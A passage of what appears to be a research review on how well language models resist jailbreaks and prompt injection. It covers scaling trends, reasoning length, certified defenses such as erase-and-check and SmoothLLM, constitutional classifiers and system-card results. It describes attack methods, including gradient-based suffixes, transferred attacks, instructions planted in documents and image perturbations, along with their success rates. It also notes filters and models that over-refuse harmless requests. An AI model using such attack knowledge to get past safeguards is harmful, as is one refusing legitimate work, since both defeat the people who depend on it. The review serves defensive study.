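Most of the rise from 33% to 55% comes from the largest model, so it does not show a clear effect of size. At the other sizes, the attack succeeded about as often as a direct request, or less often. These models answered more than a third of harmful requests without any attack, compared with 9.7% for GPT-4 Turbo, so the success rates mainly reflect how rarely the models refused to begin with. Wu, Li and colleagues themselves point to DeepSeek's weaker safety training. The same problem affects the small models that Wang and colleagues tested, 37% of which complied with more than half of direct harmful requests.

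A weak model may also fail to produce harmful content because it can't write a useful answer. Wang and colleagues found, for instance, that some small models gave repetitive responses. Larger models lose this accidental protection, so attacks can succeed more often even if refusals are no easier to break. Howe and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only attacks on inputs that the model had answered correctly or refused before the attack.

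The effect of model size also depends on the type of attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. With the larger model, the success rate fell from 99% to 73% for the gradient-based attack, but only from 99% to 94% for the template attack. The compute needed to succeed on half of the requests rose about 20-fold for the gradient-based attack and 2.8-fold for the template attack. The 20-fold figure overstates the gain in robustness, because the larger model has 14 times as many parameters and each step of the attack therefore takes roughly 14 times as much compute. The number of steps rose by less than half.

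An attacker may not need gradients from the target model. Ehghaghi and colleagues also prepared gradient-based attacks on one open model and used them on another, Qwen3-8B, where they succeeded 15% of the time. That rate is low, but the attacker can reuse prompts that work.

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, attacked seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in November 2026. Larger models tended to be more robust, but the result is too uncertain to settle whether size helps. The rank correlation between size and attack success was −0.64, with a p-value of 0.12. With only seven models, the correlation would have to be nearly −0.8 to reach the usual 5% significance level. Some smaller models were also more robust than larger ones. Attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, but 30.8%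 of the time on a Llama model less than half as large.

The sign of the trend depends on what counts as a successful attack. Niloy and Rahaman had a language model judge the responses and counted partly harmful ones as successes. If only fully harmful responses count, the correlation in their figures is about +0.3. They had not yet validated the judge against human labels, and the judge was one of the seven models under test.

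### The capability gap

The strongest evidence that general progress helps defenders comes from comparing a model's capability with its attacker's. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target language models. The 29 targets included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers first removed the attackers' refusals so that reluctance to attack wouldn't distort the results, then recorded the best result of four attack methods for each pair.

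They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. If the attacker's score is a and the target's is t, both as fractions, the capability gap is

gap = ln(a/(1 − a)) − ln(t/(1 − t)).

For a typical target, the fitted success rate is

1 / (1 + exp(0.79 − 1.73 × gap)).

By this formula, an attacker as capable as its target succeeds on about 31% of requests. If the attacker scores 60% and the target 80%, the rate falls to about 8%. If the scores are reversed, it rises to about 71%. A curve fitted only to Qwen2.5 models also predicted attack success on the closed reasoning models well. Panfilov and colleagues infer that human testers will find it harder to jailbreak future models.

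The study can't establish that capability itself causes the robustness, because newer models are usually more capable and may also have had more safety training. The trend may therefore not be good news for ordinary training. Safety training can matter a lot, as four early Llama models show. They were far more robust than their exam scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety training and, for one of them, probable adversarial training. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

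The protection is also temporary because it depends on the gap between attacker and target, and a deployed model stays the same while attackers gain access to better ones. With a target at 80%, an attacker that improves from 60% to 80% raises its success rate from about 8% to 31%. By contrast, the radius of a correct certificate doesn't shrink when attackers improve.

A large public competition found a weaker link between capability and robustness. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, reports 1.8 million attacks on 22 leading models in March and April 2025. The models acted as agents with simulated tools in 44 scenarios, and nearly 2,000 participants tried to make them break their stated policies. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly. More capable models tended to be somewhat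 less vulnerable, with large exceptions. For example, GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust.

People in the competition could learn from one another's attacks over a month, while Panfilov and colleagues limited each automated attack to 25 attempts per request. Many competition attacks also hid instructions in documents or other data that the agent read. These indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks through the chat. Recognizing harmful requests may not help a model much when each step looks like part of a legitimate task. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so neither measures the robustness of the newest models.

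### More reasoning at inference time

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them do so for longer. This improves performance on ordinary tasks, so any robustness it brings would not require separate work on defenses. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether longer reasoning makes models more robust, using two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They didn't train the models against the attacks in the study or tell them what form an attack would take.

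On tasks with clear rules, more reasoning usually reduced the success rate of attacks towards zero. In one set of experiments, models solved arithmetic problems while an attacker tried to force a particular wrong answer by controlling a marked part of the prompt that the models were told to ignore. Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker put in more effort, but for a fixed effort the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned more. In another experiment, the attacker planted instructions in a web page that the model had to read, and more reasoning reduced the success rate to zero in most settings.

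Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 human testers attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The testers looked for prompts that made the model violate the company's content policies, then tried the successful ones at the other levels.

| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
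| Average number of attempts before an attack worked | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that succeeded (%) | 36 | 30 | 21 | 20 | 19 |

At the highest level, a human attacker needed 23 attempts instead of 11. This is a real gain from a general improvement, but the attacker will still succeed in an afternoon. The success rate of prompts from other levels also falls little after the third level, where it is around one in five.

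The benefit was smallest for harmful requests. When an automated attacker could rephrase such requests freely, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of the task. Many requests concern information with both legitimate and harmful uses. A rephrased version may no longer violate the model's policy even though the grader still counts the answer as harmful, so some of these successes may not be failures of robustness.

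They list four conditions for a model to respond safely under attack: it can tell instructions from data, a safety policy exists, the model knows the policy, and it applies the policy to unfamiliar inputs. Their results suggest that reasoning helps with the last condition. The others depend on training and on the people who write the policy.

### Limits on the gains from reasoning

Later work on open models supports this division. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) varied the reasoning length of 12 open models from 100 to 16,000 tokens. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the instructions planted in its data with the shortest reasoning and about 75% with the longest. It kept a secret in its prompt about 60% of the time with the shortest reasoning and 80% with the longest. But Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests however long it reasoned,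 and the other models' refusal rates also changed little.

The gains against planted instructions depended on a rule in the prompt against following them. Longer reasoning gave the model more opportunity to apply the rule. The rule takes almost no effort to write, but it is a defense against attacks, so even this result doesn't come from ordinary training alone.

Long reasoning can also create a risk if an attacker can read it, because a secret or harmful instruction that appears there leaks even if the final answer omits it. If each token independently had a one in 10,000 chance of revealing something, the chance of a leak would be about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. When Wu, Xiang and colleagues judged only the reasoning, they found that robustness to harmful requests fell by 20 to 40% as reasoning grew longer. Hiding the reasoning reduces the problem, but participants in a 2025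 contest extracted hidden reasoning from both o1-preview and o1-mini.

Results on harmful requests may be flat because the decision to refuse comes before most of the reasoning. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) examined four open reasoning models. They trained a linear classifier on the model's internal state at the first reasoning token to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliant answers, reached about 88% for the best-predicted model, compared with 50% for guessing.

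They then cut the reasoning off after its first fifth and sampled several continuations. The decisions varied about as little as they would if 95% of the continuations from each cut-off point reached the same one. Switching reasoning on or off left the usual decision unchanged for 70–97% of prompts. Where decisions changed, reasoning made three models comply more often with both harmful and harmless requests, and made the fourth refuse both more often. Reasoning thus traded safety for usefulness or the reverse, which a developer could also do by adjusting the refusal training.

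These findings are compatible with the OpenAI results on arithmetic and web pages, where the model had a clear rule to check, but they make it seem less likely that longer reasoning will protect against requests for harmful content. In the agent competition, too, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only slightly more robust, and longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini.

The gain from reasoning against image attacks seems to depend on earlier adversarial training. In the OpenAI study, images prepared against a different model fooled a version of o1 with vision. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that attack success fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning. They suggest that a model can't follow a safety rule if the attack has already corrupted its understanding of the input. If so, more computation at inference time should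 mainly help models whose training included data similar to the attacked data.

McDonald and colleagues tested this with three related vision-language models, one with no adversarial training, one with a moderate amount and one with a great deal. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16/255 and tried to make the model repeat an insulting sentence written in the image. The researchers then added an instruction to ignore text in the image. They measured resistance by the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model gives the target sentence a lower probability. After 300 attack steps, the instruction had raised the loss from 12.4 to 21.1 for the most robust model and from 7.0 to 7.2 for the middle one. The attack succeeded against the model without adversarial training despite the instruction.

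A larger reasoning model, built on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss 20B, followed the same pattern. Longer reasoning added little robustness to the original model, but it helped significantly after McDonald and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned the part that processes images. In their other experiments, extra computation helped the less robust models once the researchers limited the attacker to smaller changes.

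## Certificates for language models

Researchers have certified the robustness of several systems built around language models. The guarantees cover a few changed tokens, an added string of limited length or a small change to an attached image. Most apply to a filter that screens the prompt before it reaches the chat model. None covers an attack that can freely reword a request.

### Why image certificates do not carry over

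A pixel value can change by a tiny amount, but the smallest edit to a text replaces, inserts or deletes a whole character or token. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) therefore measures changes to text by the Levenshtein distance, the fewest such edits needed to turn one string into another. Smoothing also needs a different kind of noise for text than for images.

An attacker also has more freedom with a chatbot, because they write the whole prompt and have no reason to make the attack hard to notice. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that the text an attacker adds to a harmful request can be longer than the request itself.

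The architecture is a further obstacle because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs. An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over all the tokens, and the weights depend on products between the vectors. A simple example leaves out the learned matrices and has three tokens, represented by the single numbers 0, s and −s. The first token's weight on each token is proportional to the exponential of the product of their two numbers. When the first token is at 0, all three weights are equal, so the average is 0. If it moves to a small value t, the average becomes about (1 + 2s²)t/3. The slope is 67 when s is 10 and 6,667 when s is 100, and it grows without limit as s increases.

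Real models normalize their vectors, which keeps the inputs to attention bounded. But Brau and colleagues note that the slope of layer normalization grows without limit as the entries of a token's vector become equal. Replacing the dot products in attention with squared distances gives a finite bound, but the bound gets worse as the text gets longer. Another design, LipsFormer, replaces every component of the transformer with one that has a finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they think these designs are more useful for stabilizing training than for certification.

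Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, compute a Lipschitz constant with respect to edit distance for convolutional text classifiers, which don't use attention. During training they divide each layer's output by its constant, which makes the whole network 1-Lipschitz. One run of the network then gives the certified number of edits. On AG-News, a set of news articles in four topics, they certified 38.80% of the test articles against one edit and 13.93% against two. The topics are equally common, so a classifier that always gave the same answer would score 25% at any distance, which is better than their result at two edits. The certificates are fast to compute, but they required a special training method.

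### Erasing what the attacker added

Kumar and colleagues get a much stronger guarantee by assuming that the attacker only adds tokens to the harmful request. Their method, erase-and-check, places a filter in front of the chat model. To defend against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the filter checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. If it flags any of these 21 versions as harmful, the system rejects the prompt. When the suffix is no longer than 20 tokens, one version is the original request, so the system rejects the prompt if the filter flags that request on its own.

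The certified accuracy is therefore the filter's accuracy on unmodified harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues tested two filters on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. Llama 2, which they only instructed to sort prompts into harmful and harmless, caught 92%. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they fine-tuned for the task, caught all 120 held-out test requests. When the DistilBERT filter ran without the erasing step, 12-token suffixes found by the GCG attack reduced its detection rate to zero.

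A language model can thus receive a useful certificate without being changed, but the procedure around it is a targeted defense. The filter is trained to recognize harmful content, while the proof relies on the erasing step.

A filter's accuracy on safe prompts matters as much as its certificate, because a filter that rejected every prompt would have a perfect certificate. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the Llama 2 filter accepted 97% of safe prompts and the DistilBERT filter 98%. These rates are measured and carry no guarantee. Accuracy on safe prompts is harder to maintain when the attacker may insert tokens elsewhere, because the filter must check more versions of each prompt and rejects a safe prompt if it mistakes any version for harmful.

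| Where the attacker may add up to 20 tokens | Versions to check for a 40-token prompt |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 611 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 620 billion |

If the filter wrongly flagged one safe version in a thousand, independently, it would reject 2% of safe prompts in the first case and 46% in the second. Llama 2's accuracy did fall faster for blocks inserted anywhere, and Kumar and colleagues tested it only up to 12 tokens. DistilBERT, which they had trained on safe prompts with parts erased, still accepted 98.3% of safe prompts when checking for blocks of up to 30 tokens. For scattered tokens, they tested at most six, which took 28 seconds per prompt.

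### Voting over damaged prompts

SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, is meant to protect the chat model's own answers against jailbreaks. It makes several copies of the prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and runs the model on every copy. A judge labels each answer as a successful jailbreak or not, and the system returns an answer with the majority label. The model needs no further training.

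The guarantee depends on an assumption about the attack. It supposes that an adversarial suffix stops working whenever at least k of its characters change. One can then calculate how often a random copy has that many changes in the suffix, and how likely most copies are to be harmless. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Vicuna, and found that it doesn't hold. Attack success fell gradually as they changed more characters. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

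success rate = 0.292 e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which levels off at 1.3% however many characters change.

In November 2025 they proposed the weaker assumption that an attack still works with probability at most ε on a copy with at least k changes in the suffix. With ε at 5%, the curve gives k = 6. Their example is a prompt of 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, with 24 characters changed in each copy. About 98% of copies then have six or more changes in the suffix, so at least 93% are harmless. By their formula, the defense succeeds about 98% of the time with three copies. They recommend ten, which raises the rate to more than 99.9%.

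That calculation assumes that every attack has an independent 5% chance of succeeding on each copy. But Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate the 5% from success rates across many attacks, and those rates could differ widely. If one suffix in twenty survived almost any damage and the rest always failed, the average would also be 5%, but adding more copies would not stop the suffix that survived.

An attacker who knows about the defense can also look for such suffixes. The revised guarantee doesn't cover this, because it assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the damaged copies. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) optimized 20-token suffixes against the whole defended system. On Llama 2 with SmoothLLM, 32% of their 50 harmful requests no longer got a refusal. Their settings may have differed, but the result shows how much the guarantee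 depends on the attacks used to estimate ε. The guarantee is better described as a forecast for known attacks than as a certificate in the sense used for images.

### Keeping a random subset of tokens

A majority vote can give a proof if each copy of the prompt omits some tokens. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. They keep the system prompt and chat template intact, choose k of the user's N tokens at random, and stop the model from attending to the others. The model decides whether to refuse based on what remains. They repeat this for many random choices and take the majority decision.

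Suppose an attacker has replaced r tokens. A copy that happens to contain none of them is identical to a copy of the original prompt, so the model treats it the same way. The probability of such a copy is

ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In the remaining share of copies, 1 − ρ, the worst case is that every vote for the correct decision changes sides. The correct decision loses at most 1 − ρ and its rival gains at most 1 − ρ, so the original lead must exceed 2(1 − ρ). With two possible decisions, the winning share must therefore exceed 1.5 − ρ.

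Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and each random sample keeps 10. If five tokens are edited, a sample misses all of them with probability ρ = 0.58, and certification requires a vote above about 92% on the original prompt. For six edits, ρ is 0.52 and the vote must exceed 98%. For seven, ρ is 0.47 and even a unanimous vote is not enough for a certificate.

| Tokens kept out of 100 | Vote needed to certify one edit | Most edits any vote can certify |
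|---|---|---|
| 5 | over 55% | 12 |
| 10 | over 60% | 6 |
| 20 | over 70% | 3 |
| 30 | over 80% | 1 |
| 50 or more | impossible | 0 |

Real attack strings are longer than this. Chen and colleagues describe suffixes of 20 tokens as the standard test. Longer prompts allow more edits if the number of kept tokens stays the same. Keeping 10 tokens out of 1,000 could certify up to 66 edits, but the model would have to recognize a harmful request from 1% of its text.

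Cheng and colleagues report much larger radii, including a median of eight tokens with 70% of the prompt kept, but these don't follow from their proof. The proof derives the condition above, while the theorem as printed requires a lead of only 1 − 2ρ, which is smaller by 1. A simple case shows the printed condition is wrong. If the model refuses unless it sees one particular token, an attacker can replace another token in the prompt with that one. It then appears in 70% of the copies, so the model no longer refuses most of them.

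The method also needs extra training, because ordinary language models give erratic answers when much of the text is missing, and a vote close to 50% certifies nothing. Cheng and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to make the right safety decision on incomplete prompts. With 10% of the tokens kept, the fine-tuned model still scored only 34.2% on MMLU, a four-option exam on academic subjects, which is not far above guessing. With 70% kept it scored 67.9%, but no edit can be certified at that rate. The training reduced GCG's measured success rate from 84.2% to 1.2% with 70% kept, a result that doesn't depend on the theorem.

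### Lowering the threshold for an alarm

Chen and colleagues certify a detector built from a language model without retraining the model. Their system prompt asks a chat model whether a request is harmful, and they run the model on randomly damaged copies of the request. One version hides each token with probability β. The attacker's d edits are all hidden with probability β^d, so if a share p of the copies of the original request raises an alarm, at least p − (1 − β^d) of the copies of the attacked request must too.

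With a β of 0.1, an edited token is hidden in only 10% of copies, so an ordinary majority vote can't certify even one edit. Chen and colleagues instead reject a prompt if at least 0.0046% of its copies, or about one in 22,000, raise an alarm. If every copy of the original request raises an alarm, this rule can certify four edits, because all four are hidden in 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, of copies, which is above the threshold. Because the threshold is so low, they need a million copies per request.

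On AdvBench, the average certified radius for edits anywhere in the request was 2.00 tokens for a GPT-4o detector and 1.00 for Vicuna-7B. Replacing tokens with random ones instead of hiding them gave 2.02 and 1.02. Chen and colleagues also considered an attacker who can't change the first ten tokens. They added padding after the request, raised β to 0.25, and certified an average of 6.57 substitutions for a Llama-3-8B detector. At that β, hiding tokens can't certify more than seven substitutions. The 6.57 average applies to tokens replaced within the padded text, not to an appended suffix of arbitrary length.

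An unchanged model can therefore have a small certificate, but this requires a very sensitive alarm. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold by testing harmless prompts from another benchmark, and they say this doesn't establish the false-alarm rate in general use. When they raised the threshold to 10% or 50%, the average radius for edits anywhere fell to zero.

### Images attached to a prompt

Gaussian smoothing works when the attacker can change only an image that accompanies the text. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*) applied it to LLaVA 1.6, an open model that reads images and text, without retraining the model. They kept a harmful text prompt fixed, added noise to the image, and used another language model, Gemma 2, to label each answer harmful or harmless. The usual smoothing certificate then applies to the majority label.

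The reported average radius is similar to those of smoothed image classifiers. One of the four prompts shown in detail had no certificate, because the model mostly gave harmful answers to the noisy images. Computation is less of a problem than it is for text. Using 100 noisy copies instead of 10,000 gave about half the radius and took 2.8 seconds on four A100 processors, compared with about 1.6 seconds for an ordinary answer.

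The judge can make mistakes, so Seferis and colleagues prove a correction. If the judge mislabels harmful and harmless answers at the same rate ε and labels a share q of all answers harmless, the true harmless share is (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). When q is above one half, this is at least q, so they conclude that q is a safe estimate even if ε is unknown. That conclusion can fail if the two error rates differ. Suppose 60% of the answers are harmful, and the judge misses half of those but never mislabels a harmless one. It labels 70% of the answers harmless when only 40% are. A proof about the model's answers therefore requires a bound on how often the judge misses harmful ones.

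Certifying text and images together is harder because an attacker can stay within the certified limit for each and still change the joint decision. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive a joint certificate in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* and apply it to LLaVA-Guard, an existing safety filter. They chose 400 memes whose text and image each pass the filter alone but fail together, and averaged their results over the 100 or so for which at least one method gave a nontrivial certificate.

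The average certified budget was 3.07 when the attacker could only append tokens to the text, and 0.33 when the attacker could change any token. With five or more appended tokens, certification was nearly useless even if the image hardly changed. Delattre and colleagues also report an average image radius of 3.76 with one appended token. This figure isn't comparable with those for smoothed image classifiers, because they use the same very low alarm threshold as Chen and colleagues. With noise of σ = 1, that threshold alone adds 3.9 to an image-only radius compared with a majority vote. A full joint certificate took about 500 seconds per input on an H100 processor.

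### The filter's verdict and the model's answer

A proof that a filter will reject a prompt guarantees that the prompt will not get a harmful answer, provided the system never passes rejected prompts to the chat model. The proof does not cover harmful requests that the filter misses in their plain form, such as the 8% that Llama 2 missed in erase-and-check. A "safe" verdict also does not prove that the chat model's answer will be harmless, because the filter checks only the request.

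Chen and colleagues describe two ways to certify the model's output instead. One is to prove that the answer won't begin with "sure", the opening that many automated attacks aim for, but this stops only attacks with that target. The other is to judge complete answers and certify the share that is safe, which covers any kind of harm the judge can recognize. They consider this hard in practice and certify only detectors.

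A certified share also allows individual failures. If 60% of a model's answers to noisy inputs are harmless, an answer drawn at random is still harmful 40% of the time. To avoid these failures, the system must return an answer from the majority, as SmoothLLM does, and the judge must have labeled that answer correctly.

### Edits and meaning

Certificates for image classifiers rely on the assumption that a small enough change to an image leaves the correct answer the same. In text, changing one word can change what a user is asking for. "How do I kill this process?" is an ordinary computing question, but replacing "process" with "person" makes it a request for help with murder. A filter certified against one-word edits at either sentence must give both the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them.

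Chen and colleagues estimated how soon this happens on AdvBench. They marked the tokens that carry the harmful meaning of each request and found that removing the information in about three of them usually made the request harmless. If a detector classified every prompt correctly, its classification would change at that point, so its radius could average only about two. The certificate for GPT-4o is already close to this limit. A much larger radius for edits anywhere in these requests would mean that the detector also rejects harmless prompts.

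A very large radius can be a sign that the detector ignores the text. When Chen and colleagues set β to 1 in the padded setting, the certified radius became infinite because the noise replaced everything after the first ten tokens, including whatever the attacker had changed. Erase-and-check has a milder form of the same problem. If someone adds "answer by refusing and explaining why this is dangerous" to a harmful request, the complete prompt is arguably harmless, but the filter must reject it as long as the addition is within the length it covers.

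Paraphrases cause the opposite problem. A reworded request can keep its harmful meaning while almost every token changes, which puts it far outside a radius of two or six edits. Rewording also violates erase-and-check's assumption that the original request still appears in the prompt. Chen and colleagues suggest that future certificates may need to measure distance by meaning, so that paraphrases count as close and a reversal of intent counts as far. Such a guarantee would be only as reliable as the model that measures the distance, and an attacker could target that model too.

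## What added defenses buy in deployed chat models

No certificate covers an attacker who can freely reword a request, so companies that run chat models can test their defenses only by attacking them. Attacking the same model with and without a defense measures how much protection ordinary training would have to provide in its place. Anthropic has published several such comparisons. OpenAI has published results for successive models, before and after it changed how it trains them to resist attacks.

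### A filter around an unchanged model

Anthropic's best-documented defense uses two language models, one to screen the user's prompt and one to screen the chat model's answer as it is generated. The second can stop an answer partway. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained both models on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, which they call a constitution. The training data also included jailbreaks, so this is a targeted defense.

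Sharma and colleagues tested the classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which already had safety training, with 5,681 jailbreak attempts aimed at questions about chemical weapons. The attempts used techniques absent from the classifiers' augmented training data. Adding the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to under 5%. The 86% figure overstates how often a typical attack works, because the researchers had first discarded prompts that failed even on a model without safety training. Safety training alone stopped only about one in seven of the remaining attacks.

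The classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, or 19 in a sample of 5,000, and refused harmless chemistry questions more often than other traffic. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

A fixed set of attacks can't adapt to a defense, so Sharma and colleagues also paid people to break an earlier prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most harmful questions in a field. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives, though nine contained answers to more than six.

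The prototype was also unusable because it refused about 44% of all traffic. In the 2025 results, people attacked this prototype for thousands of hours, while a second system with an acceptable refusal rate faced only automated tests.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a tenth of the participants' prompts against different layers of defense. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training, and 14% succeeded after safety training. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%, a much larger reduction than safety training achieved. The rate was low even without safety training, probably because participants had altered their questions to get past the filter, often making them less harmful.

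General progress helped in one way, since larger classifiers were more robust than smaller ones trained on the same data. Similarly, larger models learn more from adversarial training.

### Cheaper filters and better coverage

The first design had a weakness: its output classifier judged each answer without seeing the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that judges the prompt and answer together. To save compute, their final system first screens each exchange with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the chat model's internal activations. Only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, go on to a separate language model.

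The table compares four designs. A high-risk jailbreak is one that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Compute relative to first design (%) | Real traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038 |
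| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

The saving in compute is the best-supported result. If the first design added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, as in 2025, the last one adds less than 1%. Its refusal rate is 0.05%, or one conversation in 2,000.

The ranking by robustness is less certain because the counts are small. At the first design's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The designs also guarded different Claude models, and the bounties and test questions changed over time.

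Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, though one may still exist. Participants in the bounty program also found no complete universal jailbreak for the third design, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Jailbreaks that get past a filter can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks of the kind that got past the first design. The model scored 74.2% without an attack, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. They expect attackers to find versions that reduce performance less.

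### Results from system cards

Developers can also train the chat model itself to resist attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests on the model without the classifiers OpenAI uses in production. The table gives the percentage of attacks each model refused.

| Type of request | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5 | 5.8 | 97.3 | 73.8 |
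| Biology, severe | 12.1 | 10.3 | 98.2 | 73.0 |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3 | 21.6 | 94.7 | 77.0 |
| Violence, severe | 38.0 | 48.3 | 98.3 | 89.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0 | 59.0 | 91.5 | 87.5 |

OpenAI credits the jump to its robustness training. The test exaggerates the jump because automated attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data, so Astra can't simply have memorized the test.

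Capability is a less likely explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than GPT-5.5 but refused no more of the biology attacks. GPT-6 Luna is the cheapest model in the GPT-6 family and scores about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's health benchmarks, yet it refused 73.8% of the high-risk biology attacks, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Health benchmarks are a rough measure of ability, and OpenAI notes that some of Luna's scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too. Still, a gap this large between models of similar ability probably comes from how OpenAI trained them.

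Results are more mixed for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads. In a test of 1,810 attacks collected by Gray Swan, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra ran with its safeguards on, so the figures don't show how much the model itself contributed.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports attack success rates with and without added safeguards. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on the model as it operated a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards. Anthropic may have trained the model against such attacks, so this result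 is not clear evidence that ordinary training is enough.

Another VentureBeat article describes later tests of a Claude browser agent in 129 environments, against an attacker that adapted to the agent's behavior. Before safeguards, 31.5% of attack attempts succeeded. According to the same article, Google said Gemini 3 was more resistant to prompt injection but gave no number. Google DeepMind (2025) had reported that training Gemini on automatically generated attacks significantly lowered their success rate, with little effect on normal tasks.

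Anthropic's current models would allow an even cleaner comparison. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while vetted organizations can apply to use Mythos. Running identical attacks on both would isolate the effect of those safeguards.

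### How long a jailbreak takes to find

Independent testers have seen safeguards improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers two years of tests on leading models. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, a roughly 40-fold improvement according to UKTN (2025). They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

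In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the Institute attributes the 40-fold gain to companies' targeted investment, such as separate classifiers and extra robustness training, rather than to model capability.

*State of Jailbreaks* reports that breaking one model took about five hours for requests related to biological weapons but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The obvious explanation is that the company had put much more work into its biology safeguards, since general capability can't easily explain a 30-fold difference within one model. This also suggests that safety training, not capability, accounts for much of the trend that Panfilov and colleagues found across chat models.

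It is hard to infer from these hours how much protection the safeguards give against a real attacker. For one set of tests, OpenAI gave the Institute prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy guidance and the reasoning of its safety monitors. An outsider without that help would presumably need longer. But once an expert has spent several hours finding a jailbreak, other people may be able to copy it in minutes.

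Progress has also been uneven. The security company Penligent, summarizing OpenAI's account, reports that the Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's release, some within hours. These jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact, unlike those Cunningham and colleagues measured. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but the Institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

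Four private testing firms found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's severity criteria. But OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them.

### Published defenses that failed

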